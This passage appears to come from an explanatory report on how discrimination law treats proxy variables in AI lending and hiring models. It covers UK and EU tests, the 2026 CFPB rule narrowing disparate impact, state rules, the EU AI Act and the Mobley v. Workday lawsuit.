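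A postcode can therefore support a claim of direct discrimination even if it is not inextricably linked to a protected characteristic, but only with evidence of the decision-maker's reasons. Weerts and colleagues leave this basis for a claim out of their framework because judges developed it for human thought processes and the cases contain no clear test that an auditor could apply to software.

First names are more closely linked to sex than to race. A woman named Mary could plausibly argue that she would have had a different name but for her sex. The argument is harder for race because, even if 95% of people with a particular name are Black, a model that marks the name down would treat the other 5% the same way. The name therefore lacks the exact correspondence with race that UK courts require. The CJEU's looser approach might help a claimant, but its ruling on country of birth weighs against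 the claim.

Several variables together might be more strongly linked to a protected characteristic than any one of them alone. Weerts and colleagues imagine a school that used to admit only boys and now also admits girls. Attendance alone no longer reveals a person's sex, but attendance combined with a high enough age does. A first name, surname and school could together reveal race in a similar way, although it isn't clear how complex a combination a court would accept. A model that penalises Black-associated names could therefore be biased under Cook and Kazinnik's definition without meeting the legal test for direct discrimination.

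### How US lenders sort their variables

US lenders usually look for proxies using both statistics and judgement. Sharma cites interviews by Black and colleagues in which practitioners described searching for variables "highly correlated with a prohibited basis" and keeping "green and yellow and red lists for variables". The colours presumably mark which variables a lender can use freely, must review or cannot use. One complaint in the interviews was that regulators have supplied no metrics or concrete guidance. Without an agreed numerical threshold, two lenders can put the same variable on different lists.

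Lenders accept credit scores even though the scores differ between demographic groups. A definition that Sharma attributes to the Federal Reserve helps explain why. Under this definition, a variable is a proxy only if it predicts the outcome solely through its association with a group. A credit score should help predict repayment even among people of the same race, so it would not be a proxy, however much it revealed about race. Prince and Schwarcz's approach would probably lead to the same conclusion.

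Sharma considers that definition insufficient because the same variable could be a proxy when a model predicts one outcome but not when it predicts another. He also argues that lenders can modify a variable instead of keeping it as is or deleting it. For example, the length of a credit history can reveal age, because a 25-year-old cannot have a 30-year history. A lender could cap the variable at ten years, which would hide the difference between a 40-year-old and a 70-year-old with long histories but still distinguish new borrowers from established ones.

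Lenders handle disparate impact separately, by comparing approval rates between groups and then searching for a model with a smaller gap. If the alternative predicts repayment less accurately, a lender may reject it on the grounds that it doesn't meet the business objective.

### Federal policy since April 2025

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, the order directed the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. An executive order can change what agencies do, but it cannot repeal a statute or overturn a Supreme Court decision.

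The largest change for lenders was a final rule from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which provides that the Act does not authorise disparate-impact claims. The rule was published on April 22, 2026, and took effect on July 21. The CFPB reasoned that the Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics and contains no wording about effects. The previous effects test, which dated from 1977, relied on congressional committee reports on the Act.

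The new rule still covers some proxies. According to the wording published by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), which opposes the change, a neutral-looking criterion remains unlawful if it functions as a proxy and the lender designed or applied it intending to favour or disadvantage a protected group. A proxy that a model learns by itself would not meet that condition.

Courts may not agree with the CFPB's reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* reports that many lenders will probably keep their testing programmes anyway, because claims can reach back five years and a future administration could revive them.

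Home loans also fall under the Fair Housing Act. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that this Act allows disparate-impact claims. In January 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed removing its regulations on such claims and leaving the matter to the courts. That proposal was still pending in August, when HUD (2026) issued a second one, modelled on a Justice Department rule of December 10, 2025, for programmes that receive its funding. Even if HUD adopts both proposals, the 2015 decision will stand. A bank that uses the same model for mortgages and car loans could therefore face a federal disparate-impact claim over the mortgages but, if the courts accept the CFPB's reading, not over the car loans.

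### State rules and the EU AI Act

Some states have moved in the opposite direction. Since January 1, 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in decisions such as recruitment and promotion, and from using ZIP codes as a proxy for protected classes. The statute does not define "proxy". If a ZIP code counts as a proxy whenever it predicts membership in a protected class, the ban would cover almost any use of ZIP codes in a segregated city. If the reason for using it matters, employers might still use ZIP codes to estimate commuting time.

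California's employment regulations on automated decisions, in force since October 1, 2025, define a proxy as a characteristic or category "closely correlated" with a protected basis. This definition depends only on a characteristic's capacity to stand in for the protected basis, and it is much broader than a test requiring an inextricable link. The regulations set no numerical threshold for the correlation. Using a proxy is unlawful only if the employer does so in a way that discriminates. Evidence that the employer tested for bias, or failed to, can count in a claim or a defence.

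The EU's AI Act regulates how organisations develop and monitor AI systems but leaves the definitions of direct and indirect discrimination to existing law. It classes recruitment systems as high-risk, and Gao and colleagues note that these systems will require conformity assessments and continuing monitoring. When adopted in 2024, the Act set these duties to begin on August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring.

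### The case against Workday

The main US test of these ideas for AI hiring is a lawsuit that Derek Mobley filed in February 2023 against Workday, whose software many large employers use to process applications. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says employers using Workday rejected him for more than 100 jobs, once at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), the first major ruling in Mobley's favour, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed his disparate-impact claims to proceed but dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination, which rested on the same facts. Mobley's application listed his degree from Morehouse, a historically Black men's college, and his graduation year of 1995. Lin found it plausible that the software could infer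 his race and age from these details, but she dismissed the intentional discrimination claims because being aware that a tool has unequal effects is not the same as intending them. For the disparate-impact claims, Mobley has to show a significant disparity, identify the practice responsible and establish that it caused the disparity.

Lin also considered who would be responsible for a hidden proxy. She described a vendor that secretly designs a tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. Employers using the tool wouldn't know this, so they would have no intent to discriminate, and the vendor could argue that it isn't the employer. Lin concluded that a vendor can be liable as the employer's agent if the employer has delegated rejecting candidates to the vendor's software.

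On June 22, 2026, she allowed claims under California law to continue because Workday allegedly runs its tools from its headquarters there. She also kept a disability claim based on "proxy indicators" such as medical leave. The question was only whether the plaintiffs had permission to add these allegations, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. Nobody has yet proved that the software uses such indicators. Workday denies the claims and says its technology considers only job qualifications, according to Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

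The plaintiffs asked the court on September 14 to let them sue on behalf of groups of applicants, and a hearing is set for March 9, 2027. More than 15,000 people have joined a group of older applicants that Lin provisionally approved in May 2025. Workday replied on November 10 that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of them. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday also argued that the plaintiffs reported the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

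That comparison addresses the right question, whether the tools caused the disparity, but it is weak evidence because most job applications fail with or without AI. Figures in BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) imply about one job offer for every 13 applications through Workday in 2024. A better test would compare the gap in rejection rates between groups at employers with the AI features on to the gap at employers with them off. For age, this would require new data, because Workday says the records it has handed over don't include applicants' ages.

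The age claim also faces a legal obstacle because two federal appeals courts have held that job applicants cannot bring disparate-impact claims under the age discrimination statute, HR Dive reports. Lin disagrees, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal that point immediately.

### Arguments for and against effects-based tests

The Supreme Court first accepted disparate-impact claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). A power company in North Carolina required a high school diploma or passing test scores for its better jobs. In the state, 34% of White men had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men, and the company had not shown that the requirements measured ability to do the work. A law that banned only intentional discrimination would have let the company keep the requirements unless someone could prove that it had adopted them in order to discriminate.

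Supporters can make the same argument more strongly about AI, because a model can learn a harmful pattern that no developer intended or noticed. The effects test also gives organisations a reason to check for such patterns. *What HUD’s Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* (Lehman, 2026) calls disparate-impact liability an important tool against housing discrimination.

HUD argues that the tests encourage the conduct that discrimination law is supposed to prevent, because an organisation that fears liability for unequal results has to monitor race and may start treating individuals differently by race to even out the figures. HUD also objects that the racial categories are arbitrary and the compliance costs high, and it quotes the executive order's claim that fear of lawsuits deters employers from using job-related tests. Finally, it argues that the statute on federally funded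 programmes prohibits only intentional discrimination, so an agency has no authority to go further.

The concern about racial balancing is serious if an employer responds to a gap by lowering the pass mark for one group. It is much weaker if the employer drops an unnecessary diploma requirement for everyone, which can narrow the gap without classifying any applicant by race. The concern is therefore strongest when a requirement predicts performance and no alternative works as well. But in those cases the employer should be able to justify the requirement, though it may have to pay for a lawsuit to do so. HUD's argument about authority concerns what Congress has banned and does not address whether unintended effects are unfair.

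### What an evaluator can borrow

The sequence of questions in a disparate-impact case works well outside court. An evaluator can measure the gap, identify the input or rule responsible, check that changing it changes the gap, and then ask whether the rule serves a need that a less harmful one could meet. The study of pymetrics measured the gap for each position but could not show whether a less harmful rule would meet the same need.

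The legal concept of intent doesn't apply to a model. It can matter when judging a developer who knew of a proxy and kept it, but the evidence would come from emails and design documents, not from a paired test. The requirement of an inextricable link is also poorly suited to evaluation. Courts need a strict test because a finding of direct discrimination leaves so little room for a defence, but an evaluator who reports that a name changed an interest rate has not yet found anyone at fault.

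The legal list of protected characteristics also does not settle which groups an evaluator should test. The list varies by country and sector, and may omit groups that a model treats badly, such as people from poorer families. The rules can change while a system stays the same. A car-loan model that nobody altered between July 20 and July 22, 2026 would have produced the same gap on both days, although the federal rule on unintended effects changed in between.
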